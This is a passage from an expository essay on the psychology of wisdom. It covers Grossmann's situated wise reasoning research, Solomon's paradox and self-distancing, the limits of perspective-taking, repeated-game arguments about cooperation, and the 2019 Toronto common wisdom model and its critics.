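Sternberg and Glück both want to judge whether a person or a decision is wise. From 2010, Igor Grossmann and his colleagues studied the narrower question of how wisely someone reasons about one problem on one occasion. A woman may see every side of her neighbour's divorce in the morning and refuse to listen to her own son in the afternoon. Researchers can record both without deciding whether she is a wise person. On this approach, King Solomon's admirers and critics in Baltes's example could both be right, because they have different occasions in mind.

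### Scoring what people say about a conflict

Grossmann's team introduced a method in 2010 in which participants talk aloud about a conflict between people or groups. *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance* (Brienza, Kung and colleagues, 2018) lists some of the questions participants are asked, such as what will happen next, why, and what people should do about it. Trained coders then look for signs of intellectual humility, awareness that things may change or turn out in several ways, attention to other people's views, and a search for compromise or resolution.

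*The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* (Grossmann and Brienza, 2018) illustrates this kind of reasoning with a letter to an advice columnist. A woman complains that around election time her husband shows political news clips to guests who are too polite to object, and refuses to stop. A wife reasoning wisely might admit that she does not know why the clips matter so much to him, remember that he has behaved differently at other times, consider what the guests want, and look for an arrangement that suits everyone. Grossmann and Brienza point out that such reasoning does not lead to a single solution. Coders could give equal marks to a wife who settles for one clip per dinner and to one who moves the politics to another evening.

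Unlike the Berlin raters, Grossmann's coders give no points for knowledge about life and do not score value relativism separately. Ruth, the social worker who would not help anyone marry off a 15-year-old, could earn full marks for understanding the parents, but she would lose marks for refusing to look for a compromise.

### A questionnaire about one event

Coding interviews takes so much time that researchers can seldom do it with large samples. General questionnaires such as Ardelt's are cheaper, but they invite flattering answers. Brienza and colleagues designed the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (SWIS) to avoid both problems. Participants recall a specific difficult event, such as a quarrel or a problem at work, and reconstruct its details. They then rate 21 statements about how they thought about it. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, give an example from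 each of its five parts:

| Part of the scale | Example |
|---|---|
| Other people's perspectives | Putting oneself in the other person's shoes |
| Change and different outcomes | Looking for other solutions as the situation changes |
| Intellectual humility | Examining whether one's own view may be wrong |
| Compromise and resolution | Trying to find a solution that works for both sides |
| An outside view | Imagining oneself as an observer |

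Brienza and colleagues tested the scale on 4,463 people. SWIS scores appeared to be independent of self-deception and of the wish to make a good impression, unlike scores on general questionnaires. One plausible reason is that people can more easily flatter themselves about being open-minded in general than about what they thought during a particular event, such as a recent argument with a relative over a dinner bill. They can still misremember the event, though.

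If the dishonest adviser filled in the SWIS about a tense conversation with the widow, he could truthfully report that he had put himself in her shoes and checked whether he had misread her. He would only have to lie about having looked for a solution that worked for both of them.

### Variation within one person

Researchers test whether wise reasoning is a lasting trait by comparing how much people differ from each other with how much each person changes from one occasion to the next. Suppose Amira scores 2, 4, 5 and 3 on four days, and her brother scores 3, 1, 4 and 2. Their averages, 3.5 and 2.5, differ by one point, but each person's scores vary by three. A psychologist who tested them only on the first day would conclude that the brother was wiser.

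In *Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges* (2016), Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen used a daily diary to record people's reflections on the day's challenges. They scored people's humility, ability to see past themselves, and attention to other people's views and to compromise. Each person's scores varied substantially, and people reasoned more wisely in social situations than in non-social ones. According to Grossmann and Brienza, wise reasoning varies at least as much within a person over several days as it does between people.

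*Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people wrote about a conflict of their own on two occasions about six weeks apart. It reports that 23% of the variation in scores lay between people, and that test-retest reliability was *r* = .48. These may be the same result, since .23 is the square of .48. If .48 is an ordinary correlation between the two sessions, lasting differences between people account for nearly half of the variation, not a quarter. Either way, more than half of the variation comes from other sources, including real changes in how people reasoned, scoring errors, and the training that some of them received between sessions.

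Averaging several occasions makes lasting differences between people easier to detect. If ρ is the share of variation that lies between people, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* occasions as *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). Going from one occasion to nine raises reliability from .23 to .73 if ρ is .23, and from .48 to .89 if ρ is .48. These figures fit the British Psychological Society's report, based on the 2016 diary study, that psychologists would need to test someone on at least nine separate occasions to estimate their usual level of wisdom.

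### The influence of surroundings

Some of this variation is linked to people's surroundings. Grossmann, Dorfman and Oakes (2019), in *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon*, argue that psychologists should study wisdom as dependent on those surroundings, from the company people are in to the country they live in. People report wiser reasoning when they are with friends, family or co-workers than when they are alone, and when they are dealing with someone of higher status. Young adults in Japan reported wiser reasoning than those in the United States. When Americans described recent quarrels, those in richer states reported less wise reasoning, as did those with more money and education.

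Grossmann and his co-authors suggest that people with few resources depend more on those around them and so have to become good at handling disagreements. That is plausible, but these comparisons are not experiments, and other differences between rich and poor states could explain the result. The finding about status may also partly reflect fear, since a waitress who could lose her job has to think hard about how her manager sees things.

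They describe most earlier methods, which look for wisdom in the individual, as "faulty and misguided". This seems too strong, since even 23% is a real difference between people. But their view suggests a practical alternative to looking for wise people. A hospital where any nurse can question a surgeon may make wiser decisions than one where nobody can, even if their staff are equally wise. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science leaves open whether wisdom belongs to a person or to a whole social system.

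### Solomon's paradox

Diaries cannot show that a situation causes people to reason more or less wisely, because people partly choose their situations. For example, someone who is already calm may be more willing to see friends. Experiments can show this, and the best known concern people's tendency to reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) calls this tendency Solomon's paradox, after King Solomon, who gave famous advice but managed his own affairs badly. The paper's modern example is Solomon Wachtler, an American chief judge who wrote landmark opinions on protecting people from spousal abuse. He later went to prison for harassing his former mistress and threatening to kidnap her daughter.

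In their first experiment, 104 University of Michigan students in romantic relationships imagined an infidelity. About half, chosen at random, imagined that their own partner had admitted to having sex with their close friend. The others imagined that the same thing had happened to a friend. All of them thought about how the relationship would develop. The researchers then asked how important it was to know more about the circumstances and to look for a compromise, and how much the students had considered the other people's perspectives. They also counted how many different outcomes each student could foresee.

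Students who thought about a friend's relationship scored more than one standard deviation higher. If we picked one student at random from each group, the one who thought about a friend would score higher nearly 80% of the time.

The second experiment, with 120 students, tested whether people could close this gap by self-distancing, which means thinking about one's own problem as an outside observer would. Some students thought about the infidelity in the first person, asking "Why am I feeling this way?" Others used their own name and "he" or "she". The third experiment repeated this with 469 American adults, who thought about a betrayal involving friends or relatives. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in scores each comparison accounts for.

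| Comparison | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's problem against one's own in the first person | 12% | 5% |
| One's own problem in the third person against the first person | 6% | 1.5% |
| Someone else's problem against one's own in the third person | 0.4% | 0.7% |

In both experiments, people reasoned more wisely about their own problem in the third person than in the first. Students who used the third person did not differ significantly from those who thought about a friend. Among the adults, a small gap remained, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Grossmann and Kross say in their subtitle that self-distancing "eliminates" the difference, but "reduces" would be safer. Combining the two experiments, they estimated the remaining gap at 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.98 to 1.28. That range includes a gap as large as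 the one in the first experiment.

Older adults showed the paradox too. In 2010, Grossmann's team found that older adults reasoned more wisely than younger ones about conflicts between strangers. But in the 2014 experiment, adults aged 60 to 80 reasoned no more wisely than those aged 20 to 40, either about their own problems or about those of people close to them.

Some of the questions make the gap harder to interpret. In the second experiment, students scored higher if they agreed that a person in this situation should generally put the relationship's well-being above her own interests. A student whose boyfriend has slept with her close friend may have good reasons to disagree. She may also find it easier to recommend compromise to a friend than to accept it herself, because the friend would be the one living with it. Part of the gap may therefore reflect what people are willing to put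 up with rather than how well they think. This objection does not apply to the number of outcomes they could foresee.

The researchers measured humility by asking participants how certain they were of their answers, and counted uncertainty as wise. In the third experiment, people who were less certain did not score higher on the other questions, so the researchers left the certainty question out of the analysis.

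### Smaller effects in later studies

*Do bystanders always see more than the players?* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2023) combined 20 samples from six studies of Solomon's paradox. On average, people scored 0.317 standard deviations higher when they reasoned about someone else's conflict than about their own (95% confidence interval 0.209 to 0.424). With a difference of that size, a person thinking about someone else's problem would outscore a person thinking about their own roughly 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

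The results varied a good deal between samples, and Lin and colleagues estimate that about 70% of this variation was not due to chance. The gap was 0.61 in the five samples that used questions like Grossmann and Kross's, but 0.225 in the fifteen that used the SWIS. It was also about twice as large in samples of fewer than 100 people as in bigger ones. This can happen when small studies that find nothing go unpublished, so the true gap may be smaller than 0.317. Lin and colleagues did not test for this because they had so few studies.

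Four of the five samples with the larger gap came from Grossmann and Kross, so it is hard to tell whether their questions, their scenarios or something else made the difference. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022) offer one explanation in *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox*. They asked people which strategies they endorsed, whereas Grossmann and Kross measured which ones people used. Many people who are furious with a partner would still agree that they should consider the partner's point of view.

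Some recent studies found no gap among Chinese participants. Cheng and colleagues asked 230 Chinese and 239 American adults to recall either their own conflict or a close friend's, and then fill in the SWIS. On its five-point scale, the Americans averaged 3.58 for their own conflicts and 3.74 for a friend's. The Chinese participants averaged 3.92 and 3.97, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Another pair of samples gave similar results. In a third study, with only Chinese participants, the gap appeared after people recalled an experience of awe, such as seeing a magnificent landscape, but not after they recalled an ordinary day.

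Cheng and colleagues suggest that a close friend's troubles may feel more like one's own in China, so people have less distance when thinking about them. But in the first study the difference between the two countries was not itself statistically significant, so that study doesn't establish that the paradox is weaker in China.

The paradox may help connect good reasoning with good aims. An honest adviser is thinking about the widow's problem, while one who wants her money is thinking about how to get it, which is his own problem. Grossmann and Kross suggest that people choosing an adviser should consider whether his own interests are at stake, since this may bias his reasoning. Dishonest advisers may therefore reason a little less wisely, on average, than honest ones. But an effect of this size leaves many exceptions, and a dishonest adviser can also distance himself from his own problems.

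### Training people to distance themselves

Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues tested whether people could learn self-distancing as a habit. For four weeks, 149 Canadian adults, most of them students, kept a diary about each day's most important social event. Half wrote in the third person ("Chris thinks", "Chris feels") and half in the first. A week before the diary period and a week after it, everyone came to a laboratory and wrote about a recent conflict. Coders who did not know which group a person was in scored these accounts on a scale from 1 to 5.

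People who had written in the third person improved by 0.13 points, while the others hardly changed. The difference between these changes was statistically significant but small. The two groups' scores after the training did not differ significantly.

The training improved only some parts of wise reasoning. People showed more humility, gave more attention to other people's perspectives, and more often looked for a way to resolve the conflict, but they did not become more aware that things might change or more likely to look for a compromise.

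A second experiment, with 406 American and Canadian adults online, lasted only a week but had clearer results. All the groups improved, including one whose members could write however they liked, but the third-person group improved about twice as much as the others and scored higher afterwards. It improved on all five themes, though by only 0.04 points on compromise. The researchers tested participants a day after the training instead of a week, so some of the benefit may have been short-lived.

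Grossmann and colleagues acknowledge that other teams still need to replicate the results and that the training may not help with political or financial decisions. They also note that people sometimes talk about themselves in the third person to promote themselves, which is less likely to make them wiser.

People who learn a strategy don't necessarily use it. Grossmann (2026), in *Wisdom is easier when it's someone else's problem*, admits that after two decades of studying wisdom he still gets riled up and looks for ways to show that he is right. He will also walk five kilometres to the highest-rated coffee shop when a good enough one is nearby, and arrive too hungry and tired to enjoy it.

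### A process or a virtue?

If someone reasons wisely about a quarrel on Monday and foolishly about a similar one on Tuesday, it seems natural to call Monday's reasoning wise, rather than the person. On this view, wisdom is a way of reasoning that some situations make more likely and others less likely, and a wise person is someone who reasons this way more often than most people do. This is a particularly pure procedural conception, since it defines wisdom without reference to a person's character or aims.

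Many philosophers would object that someone who is wise only some of the time is not wise at all. Aristotle held that a virtuous act must come from a firm and unchanging character. By that standard, someone who listens to people only when she has nothing to lose does not have practical wisdom.

Grossmann and Brienza reply that people who expect "true wisdom" to be stable make the common mistake of assuming that everything has a hidden, unchanging essence. They propose to describe a trait by how often a person is in each state and in what circumstances. Amira's trait would be her whole pattern of scores, including her low scores when she is alone.

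Their reply explains why people might expect too much consistency, but it does not refute Aristotle, who described a standard rather than the average person. If most people's reasoning varies from day to day, he could conclude that most people are not wise, as the Berlin scores also suggest. To refute him, researchers would have to show that even the best candidates for wisdom are inconsistent, and Solomon is only one example.

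A stable virtue could also produce unstable scores. Suppose Amira listens patiently to her daughter on Monday, and on Tuesday she refuses to discuss a bill from a plumber who never came. Her score drops, though she may have judged both situations correctly. To tell this from a real lapse, a researcher would have to decide how much humility each situation deserved, and the scales do not include that judgment.

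### Form and fairness

Coders can score an answer without judging its content. In the training study, they gave 1 point if a person did not mention a theme, 2 if she mentioned it once without discussing it in depth, and 5 if she mentioned it several times and discussed it in depth at least twice. This makes scoring reliable, but a high score for compromise shows only that someone looked for one, not that it was fair.

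Suppose the widow notices that the dishonest adviser has charged her £4,000 in fees she never agreed to. She complains, and both write about the quarrel for a study. The adviser admits that he may have misjudged how much she understood. He describes how frightened she is of running out of money, considers how she might feel in a month's time, and explains at length why refunding half would be a sensible compromise. He scores well on every theme, although he owes her the whole sum. Although the widow is right, she scores 1 out of 5 for compromise because she writes that he took her money and that she wants all of it back.

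## Whether wise reasoning makes people cooperate or exploit others better

The quarrel over fees is invented, and a defender of procedural definitions could say it isn't typical. Perhaps people who admit what they don't know and consider other people's views usually treat those people better. If so, a definition of wisdom would not need to mention good ends, because good reasoning would tend to produce them.

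Grossmann and Brienza write that wisdom, unlike intelligence, appears to go with cooperative intentions and behaviour. Johnson and colleagues hope the same will be true of AI and cite one set of experiments as evidence that it is true of people.

### Sharing money with strangers

Those 2017 experiments, from Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel's *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation*, used a public goods game. Four strangers each get 40 cents and decide how much to put into a common pot. The researchers double the pot and split it evenly among all four, regardless of who paid in. If everyone puts in everything, each player gets 80 cents. If one player keeps her 40 cents while the others put in all of theirs, she ends up with a dollar and they get 60 cents each. Every cent she contributes returns only half a cent to her, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. The game lasts one round and the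 players are anonymous, so being generous cannot improve her reputation.

In the first study, 634 people played online. They also recalled a difficult experience with a friend and rated how they had reasoned about it, on a scale with the same five parts as the SWIS. Some had to decide on their contribution within ten seconds, some had to wait at least ten seconds, and the rest had no time instructions. Among those who had to wait, people who reported wiser reasoning gave more. In the other two groups, wise reasoning made no detectable difference.

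In their supplement, Grossmann and colleagues report how strongly each part of the scale correlated with contributions:

| Part of wise reasoning | Had to wait | No time instructions | Had to hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for compromise | .19 | −.01 | .13 |
| An outside view | .19 | .03 | −.02 |
| Change and different outcomes | .18 | −.06 | .04 |
| Other people's perspectives | .13 | −.01 | −.02 |
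| Intellectual humility | .10 | .00 | .06 |

Only the top three correlations in the first column are statistically significant, and even the largest accounts for less than 4% of the variation in contributions.

### A result built into the scale

The scale counts seeking compromise as part of wise reasoning, so it partly measures the willingness to cooperate that it is supposed to predict. Suppose two people each score 3 out of 5 on each of humility, perspectives, change and an outside view. One wants a settlement that suits both sides and scores 5 for compromise, while the other wants to win and scores 1. Their averages are 3.4 and 2.6, although they differ only in what they want. If the first person then shares more money, psychologists have learned that people who like to settle fairly in one situation tend to do so in another.

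This doesn't explain the whole result, since taking an outside view and attending to change predicted contributions about as well as compromise did. But the parts of the scale overlap, so some of those correlations may come from compromise too. Humility and attention to other people's perspectives, which are central to most procedural definitions, had the weakest correlations with contributions. With only about 200 people in the group, that ranking could be due to chance.

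Pursuing virtue could also lead people to reason more wisely. Huynh, Oakes and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom in Virtue*, found that people who pursue virtue reason more wisely about their personal conflicts. A woman who wants to be fair to her sister, for example, has a reason to ask how her sister sees their quarrel. If she asks for that reason, her good aim produced the good reasoning, and a definition of wisdom that mentions only the reasoning leaves out its cause.

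Experiments that change how people reason can deal with both problems. In their second study, Grossmann and colleagues told 547 people to think about the game either in the first person or, using their own names, in the third. People who thought in the first person gave less if they took longer to decide, but the time taken made no significant difference among those who thought in the third person. The researchers found similar results in a third study of 464 people, in which they put the words "bird's-eye view" or "here and now" at the top of each page.

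Neither the pronouns nor the banners mention compromise, so these results are not circular. But people chose how long to think, and slow deciders may differ from quick ones in other ways. Only the third study assigned both the viewpoint and a ten-second delay at random. The delay had no significant direct effect on contributions, whichever banner people saw, though the researchers found an indirect effect through the time people actually took.

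Grossmann and colleagues suggest that an outside view shifts people's attention from the immediate reward to ideals such as being a fair and just person. People in the third study who mentioned moral concerns did give more. If this explanation is right, self-distancing helps people act on values they already have, so it would not make the dishonest adviser act more fairly, because he has no wish to be fair.

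### Warmer feelings toward opponents

In *Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts*, Brienza, Kung and Chao (2021) studied conflicts between groups, such as the Hong Kong protests of 2014 and the American dispute over same-sex marriage. Participants read about a conflict that involved their own group, filled in the SWIS about it, and rated how they felt about the people involved. In a combined analysis of four studies, those who reasoned more wisely felt more positive about the other group. The correlation was .21 (95% confidence interval .15 to .27), which accounts for about 4% of the variation in those feelings.

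Two experiments then tested whether a short exercise could produce this effect. In the first, some of the 776 white British and American adults answered four questions about an article on a societal conflict. The exercise slightly narrowed the gap between their feelings about fellow citizens and about immigrants. It had no robust direct effect on behavior, such as donating part of a 50-cent or 50-pence bonus to a charity for immigrants, although people with a narrower gap gave more. In the second experiment, during the COVID-19 pandemic, white Americans who did a similar exercise rated Chinese and Asian people at 66.5 on average, compared with 62.9 among those who did not. The gap between participants' ratings of different groups did not narrow significantly on a standard two-sided test.

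The exercise is circular in the same way as the scale, because its last question was how people could "work together toward arrangements that make all parties happy". Anyone who answers it has practised aiming at everyone's benefit as well as reasoning about uncertainty and other viewpoints, so the experiments cannot show which of these had the effect.

Warmer feelings toward another group are not always an improvement. One of the studies took place after a Black man died in police custody in Baltimore in 2015. Among people who identified strongly with the protesters, those who reasoned more wisely trusted the police more. Whether they were right to depends on how much the police deserved that trust. Brienza and colleagues themselves ask whether it is sometimes wise to feel negative about another group.

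Some research on metacognition avoids the circularity by testing whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Fischer and Fleming (2024), in *Why metacognition matters in politically contested domains*, report that people who were worse at telling when they were right about COVID-19 were less likely to follow public health measures such as wearing masks, even after researchers accounted for their politics and the accuracy of their beliefs. The effects in this field are small, though. Wearing a mask is also weak evidence of concern for others, because it protects the wearer too.

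The evidence on close relationships comes from two studies by Johanna Peetz and Igor Grossmann, which Ellwood (2020) describes in *Psychologists find a mindset that can foster positive feelings amid interpersonal conflict*. In the first, 243 people described a conflict they expected within two weeks, and 196 of them later reported that it had happened. Those who had reasoned more wisely beforehand felt closer to the other person afterwards and found the experience more meaningful. In the second, of 234 people, wiser reasoners also felt that the other person had treated them more fairly. But wise reasoning did not directly affect the outcome of the conflict in either study. The researchers relied on one person's account of each conflict, so they could not tell whether the other person felt any better.

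### Seeing the other side in order to win

In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008), 76 pairs of business students negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The most the buyer could pay was less than the least the seller would accept, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller wanted to go on a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. A pair that discovered this could agree on a lower price and a job for the seller.

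The researchers asked some buyers to think about the seller's interests and purposes (perspective-taking), others to imagine the seller's feelings (empathy), and the rest to concentrate on their own role. Perspective-takers reached a deal 76% of the time, compared with 54% for empathisers and 39% for the rest. The difference between perspective-takers and empathisers could be due to chance. Sellers felt best treated by the empathisers.

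These deals were good for both sides, so the buyers were not exploiting anyone. But Galinsky and colleagues conclude from three studies that perspective-taking also helps negotiators claim more for themselves, while empathy sometimes reduces their profit. A negotiator can therefore benefit from understanding the other person without feeling empathy for them, as the dishonest adviser does with the widow.

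Taking other people's perspectives can also make behaviour more selfish. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When perspective taking increases taking*, studied groups that had to share limited resources. According to *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, the researchers asked half of the participants how much they could fairly take, and asked the others to think first about what would be fair for everyone else. Those who considered the others named a smaller fair share for themselves but took more.

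A likely reason is that they expected the others to be greedy. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* (Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, 2006) suggests that imagining other people's thoughts can bring cynical theories to mind, especially when people are competing. For example, one of four colleagues sharing a cake may think that a quarter each is fair, but cut a third for herself because she imagines the other three each doing the same.

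Competition had a similar effect in *From Glue to Gasoline* (2013), by Jason Pierce and colleagues, who call perspective-taking a "relational amplifier". According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy*, the researchers asked 70 business students to recall someone they had competed or cooperated with, and to imagine negotiating with that person. Among students who recalled a competitor, those who imagined the other person's tactics were more willing to use unethical tactics themselves. Imagining the other person's tactics made no difference among students who recalled a partner.

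Another 233 students did the same exercise and then had four minutes to solve four anagrams. Two of the anagrams had no solution, so anyone who reported solving more than two was lying. Perspective-takers exaggerated more after recalling a competitor than after recalling a partner, although the anagrams had nothing to do with either person.

The instructions may explain part of this result, since asking people to imagine a rival's tactics is likely to make them suspicious. Perspective-taking is also only one part of wise reasoning. Another is humility, and someone who was humble about her guesses might be less sure that her rival was about to cheat. Brienza and colleagues argue that people can use perspective-taking alone for selfish or malicious aims, but that wise reasoning as a whole should reduce bias more consistently. In one of their studies, wise reasoning predicted warmer feelings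 toward the other group among both Christian heterosexual students and lesbian, gay and bisexual students, while perspective-taking did so only among the Christian heterosexual students.

This supports their view, but their measure of wise reasoning as a whole includes the search for compromise. Researchers could show that the reasoning itself makes people kinder by training them in humility and perspective-taking without mentioning compromise, then giving them a chance to cheat a rival, but none of these experiments did that.

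A less cooperative response is sometimes the right one. In four experiments, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) found that people who thought they had done most of a group's work became less willing to work with the group again after considering what the others had contributed. Some of them may have seen for the first time how little the others had done.

### When honesty pays

Johnson and colleagues suggest that serving others can benefit even a selfish person. They base this partly on a 1971 paper by the economist James Friedman about repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times.

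Suppose Nora, a plumber, and Amit, an electrician, can recommend each other to their customers. Each month, each of them can either do so or sell the customers' names to another firm. The table shows what they earn in a month, with Nora's earnings first:

| | Amit recommends Nora | Amit sells the names |
|---|---|---|
| Nora recommends Amit | £300, £300 | £0, £500 |
| Nora sells the names | £500, £0 | £100, £100 |

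This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Nora and Amit do business for only one month, each earns more by selling the names, whatever the other does. They therefore both sell and earn £100 each, although they could have had £300 each.

Now suppose they do business every month, and Amit will recommend Nora until she lets him down once, and never again after that. Let *d* be the value to Nora of a pound next month compared with a pound now. It reflects her patience and the chance that they will still be doing business. If she values a guaranteed pound next month at 95p, and there is a 90% chance that they will still be doing business, *d* is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

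If Nora always recommends Amit, her earnings are worth 300 + 300*d* + 300*d*² and so on, or 300 / (1 − *d*). If she sells the names, she gets £500 now and £100 in every later month, worth 500 + 100*d* / (1 − *d*) in total. Always recommending Amit is worth at least as much as selling the names if *d* is at least ½.

| Value of *d* | Recommending Amit | Selling the names |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | £429 | £543 |
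| 0.5 | £600 | £600 |
| 0.8 | £1,500 | £900 |

Wise reasoning could help here, because a hasty person may see only this month's £500. Nora would remember the following months if she thought about how the situation will change, and she would see how Amit is likely to react if she took his perspective. Grossmann and colleagues suggest that an outside view may also help people see a dilemma as one of many similar ones. In much ordinary business, where people deal with each other for years, a selfish but thoughtful person may behave almost as well as a kind one.

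But repeated dealings make cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. If Amit always sells the names, Nora is better off doing the same, however patient she is. Even if they cooperate perfectly, their customers may not benefit. Amit and Nora could agree to overcharge everyone they recommend to each other, and they would have the same incentive to keep cooperating, as would the dishonest adviser and a dishonest accountant.

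### One-off dealings, secrecy and power

The argument fails if there is no future business to protect. An adviser who is about to retire has a *d* close to zero for his clients, so he gains more by taking £500 now than £300 now. His foresight is sound, because he knows he will not need their business again.

The risk to his reputation might still restrain him. Suppose he could take £40,000 from the widow, and discovery would cost him future fees worth £200,000. Leaving aside prison, he should expect stealing to lose him money only if the chance of discovery is above one in five. A careless thief might face a 50% chance, and so an expected loss of £100,000. But if the dishonest adviser's humility and his understanding of the widow reduce the chance to 5%, his expected loss is only £10,000, so better reasoning has made the theft more profitable.

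The argument can fail when one side has much more power, even if the dealings go on for years and everyone knows about them. Suppose Rosa is a live-in carer whose visa depends on her employer. He gains £300 a month from her work if he pays her fairly and £500 if he underpays her. Amit could punish Nora by ending their arrangement, but Rosa can't leave without putting her visa at risk. Her employer can therefore gain £500 every month, which is worth more than £300 a month for any value of *d*. Patience gives him no reason to be fair, and he can use his understanding of Rosa's fears to work out how little he can pay her.

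People who are not yet born have even less power over those alive now. *The Egoism and Altruism of Intergenerational Behavior* (Wade-Benzoni and Tost, 2009) discusses conflicts between people's present interests and those of later generations. Townspeople who bury toxic waste to save money will never have to deal with the people who live there in 2150.

Johnson and colleagues mention that emotions such as shame and guilt also restrain people by making it painful to let others down. If Rosa's employer would give up more than £200 a month to avoid the guilt of underpaying her, he would pay her fairly even though she could do nothing to him. But another employer could understand Rosa just as well, be just as humble about what he knows, and feel no guilt.

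## The Toronto consensus of 2019 and the dispute over morality

An employer like that could do well on many tests of reasoning. But when wisdom researchers tried to agree on a single definition for their field, they included a moral requirement that he would fail. They met in Toronto in July 2019 as the Wisdom Task Force. Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020) published the result, the common wisdom model, in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*.

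The Toronto consensus paper had ten authors, ranging from Igor Grossmann, who studied how people reason, to Monika Ardelt, who thought wisdom includes compassion. They defined wisdom as "morally-grounded excellence in social-cognitive processing", which means thinking well, and with good aims, about problems that affect other people.

They drew partly on a survey that asked wisdom researchers how they understood and measured wisdom. According to *Wisdom in the digital age*, the most common features across definitions were moral aspirations and certain aspects of metacognition. *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking* (Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues, 2021) reports that no respondent considered emotional intelligence sufficient for wisdom and only a few considered it necessary, though respondents typically expected the two to go together.

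### Four skills and three aims

The common wisdom model combines perspectival metacognition with moral aspirations. Perspectival metacognition consists of four skills, which an invented case can illustrate. Ines thinks her father, who is 81 and lives alone, may no longer be able to drive safely.

Epistemic humility means knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Ines has been in her father's car three times this year, always in daylight, so she admits she does not know how he drives in the dark. Progress Focused's *A common model of wisdom* (2020) also includes seeing through illusions in epistemic humility. For example, Ines might notice that she first felt sure her father was dangerous in the week her son passed his driving test and started asking for a car.

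Considering diverse perspectives includes thinking ahead as well as listening to people. Ines talks to her father, his doctor and a neighbour whose children play in the road. She also thinks about how her father will manage in two years if his eyesight gets worse.

These people disagree, so Ines also needs to balance and integrate their viewpoints. The neighbour wants her father off the road, while he says that without the car he would be a prisoner in his own house. She asks more questions and learns that the neighbour worries mainly about the hour after school, and her father mostly needs the car for shopping in the morning.

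Adapting to context means fitting one's approach to the situation. A friend's mother gave up her licence as soon as her daughter asked, but Ines's father refuses anything his children suggest. He respects an old colleague who stopped driving last year, so Ines asks the colleague to talk to him.

Moral aspirations are the aims that these skills should serve. A passage from the paper, quoted in the notes to Grossmann's podcast interview *The Science of Wisdom*, lists three. Ines balances her own interests with other people's if she considers the afternoons she would have to spend driving her father around but does not let them decide the matter. She pursues truth if she arranges a driving assessment and accepts the result, instead of telling him that the garage has condemned his car. She is oriented toward shared humanity if she cares about the neighbour's children as well as her own.

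None of the four skills requires these aims. If Ines wanted the car for her son, she could be just as humble about what she knew, understand her father just as well, and choose the same colleague to persuade him. The pursuit of truth is a moral aim rather than a skill if it includes telling other people the truth. It presumably does, because the task force contrasts it with dishonesty. The dishonest adviser wants accurate information about the widow's bank account, but he does not tell others the truth.

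The published consensus has two parts, one of which is moral aspirations. A value-neutral core would have to leave these out, so it would no longer be the definition the task force agreed on.

### How the halves fit together

*Psychological Inquiry* published the model alongside nine critical commentaries. Lees and Young's complaint about theory of mind concerned the model's metacognitive half. They also asked how that half relates to the moral half.

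Lees and Young discuss the task force's example, in which a person has to deliver the rings to a friend's wedding. The only way she can get a train ticket is to steal one from a distracted passenger who looks rich. An unwise person would only apply the rule that stealing is wrong, while a wiser one would also consider that arriving without the rings might be disloyal. Lees and Young object that weighing these considerations is not metacognition. A customer in a fast-food restaurant also weighs taste against health without thinking about her own thinking. They add that the wiser person probably recognised the importance of loyalty by imagining how her friend would feel, which takes theory of mind.

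More importantly for neutrality, the wiser person in the example has two values to weigh because she already cares about both honesty and her friend. Someone who cared about neither could be just as good at weighing things up, but would consider only whether the passenger was likely to turn round.

Lees and Young found that the task force's paper relates moral aspirations to the skills in three different ways. In some passages the two look independent. A person could then have moral aspirations without the skills, like someone who means well but does harm, or the skills without the aspirations, like the "Machiavellian-like social manipulators" Lees and Young describe. In other passages, moral aspirations motivate people to use the skills. In still others, the skills come first, because they let people override the impulse to protect their own interests.

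The effect of defining wisdom by metacognition alone depends on which of these accounts is correct. If metacognition and moral aims are independent, the definition counts manipulators as wise. If moral aims motivate the metacognitive skills, it leaves out the reason people use them. The definition could safely omit moral aims only if the skills reliably produce them. In that case, Lees and Young note, teachers of wisdom could concentrate on metacognition. They cite the public goods experiments in support, though those may show only that self-distancing helps people act on values they already have.

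### What the critics missed

Judith Glück agreed with the task force that wisdom needs moral grounding. She suggested testing each proposed part of wisdom with thought experiments, as philosophers do, and tried this on morality. She concluded that moral grounding is necessary for wisdom but not sufficient, because a person who has it might still lack the ability to see other points of view.

Glück's main objection was about emotion. In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life* (2020), she admits that after twenty years of research she could give wise advice about someone else's problem, but still sometimes yells and slams doors, or would like to. She has the moral grounding and the skills, so something else must be missing. A mother who wants to learn from a row with her teenage daughter has to ask how she made it worse. This may hurt, and blaming puberty is easier.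 Glück therefore thinks the task force described wise reasoning, and that wise behaviour also requires people to understand and regulate their feelings.

She also questioned the use of a survey to find the model's parts. A researcher who looks for what nearly all experts accept will find a common denominator, and she doubted that this could contain all of wisdom. An earlier survey, by Dilip Jeste and colleagues in 2010, had asked 30 experts to rate 47 characteristics from 1 (definitely not important to wisdom) to 9 (definitely important). Glück lists the 19 with averages of at least 8, which include these:

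| Characteristic | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Recognising the limits of one's own knowledge | 8.8 |
| Sense of justice or fairness | 8.4 |
| Empathy | 8.3 |
| Ethical conduct | 8.2 |
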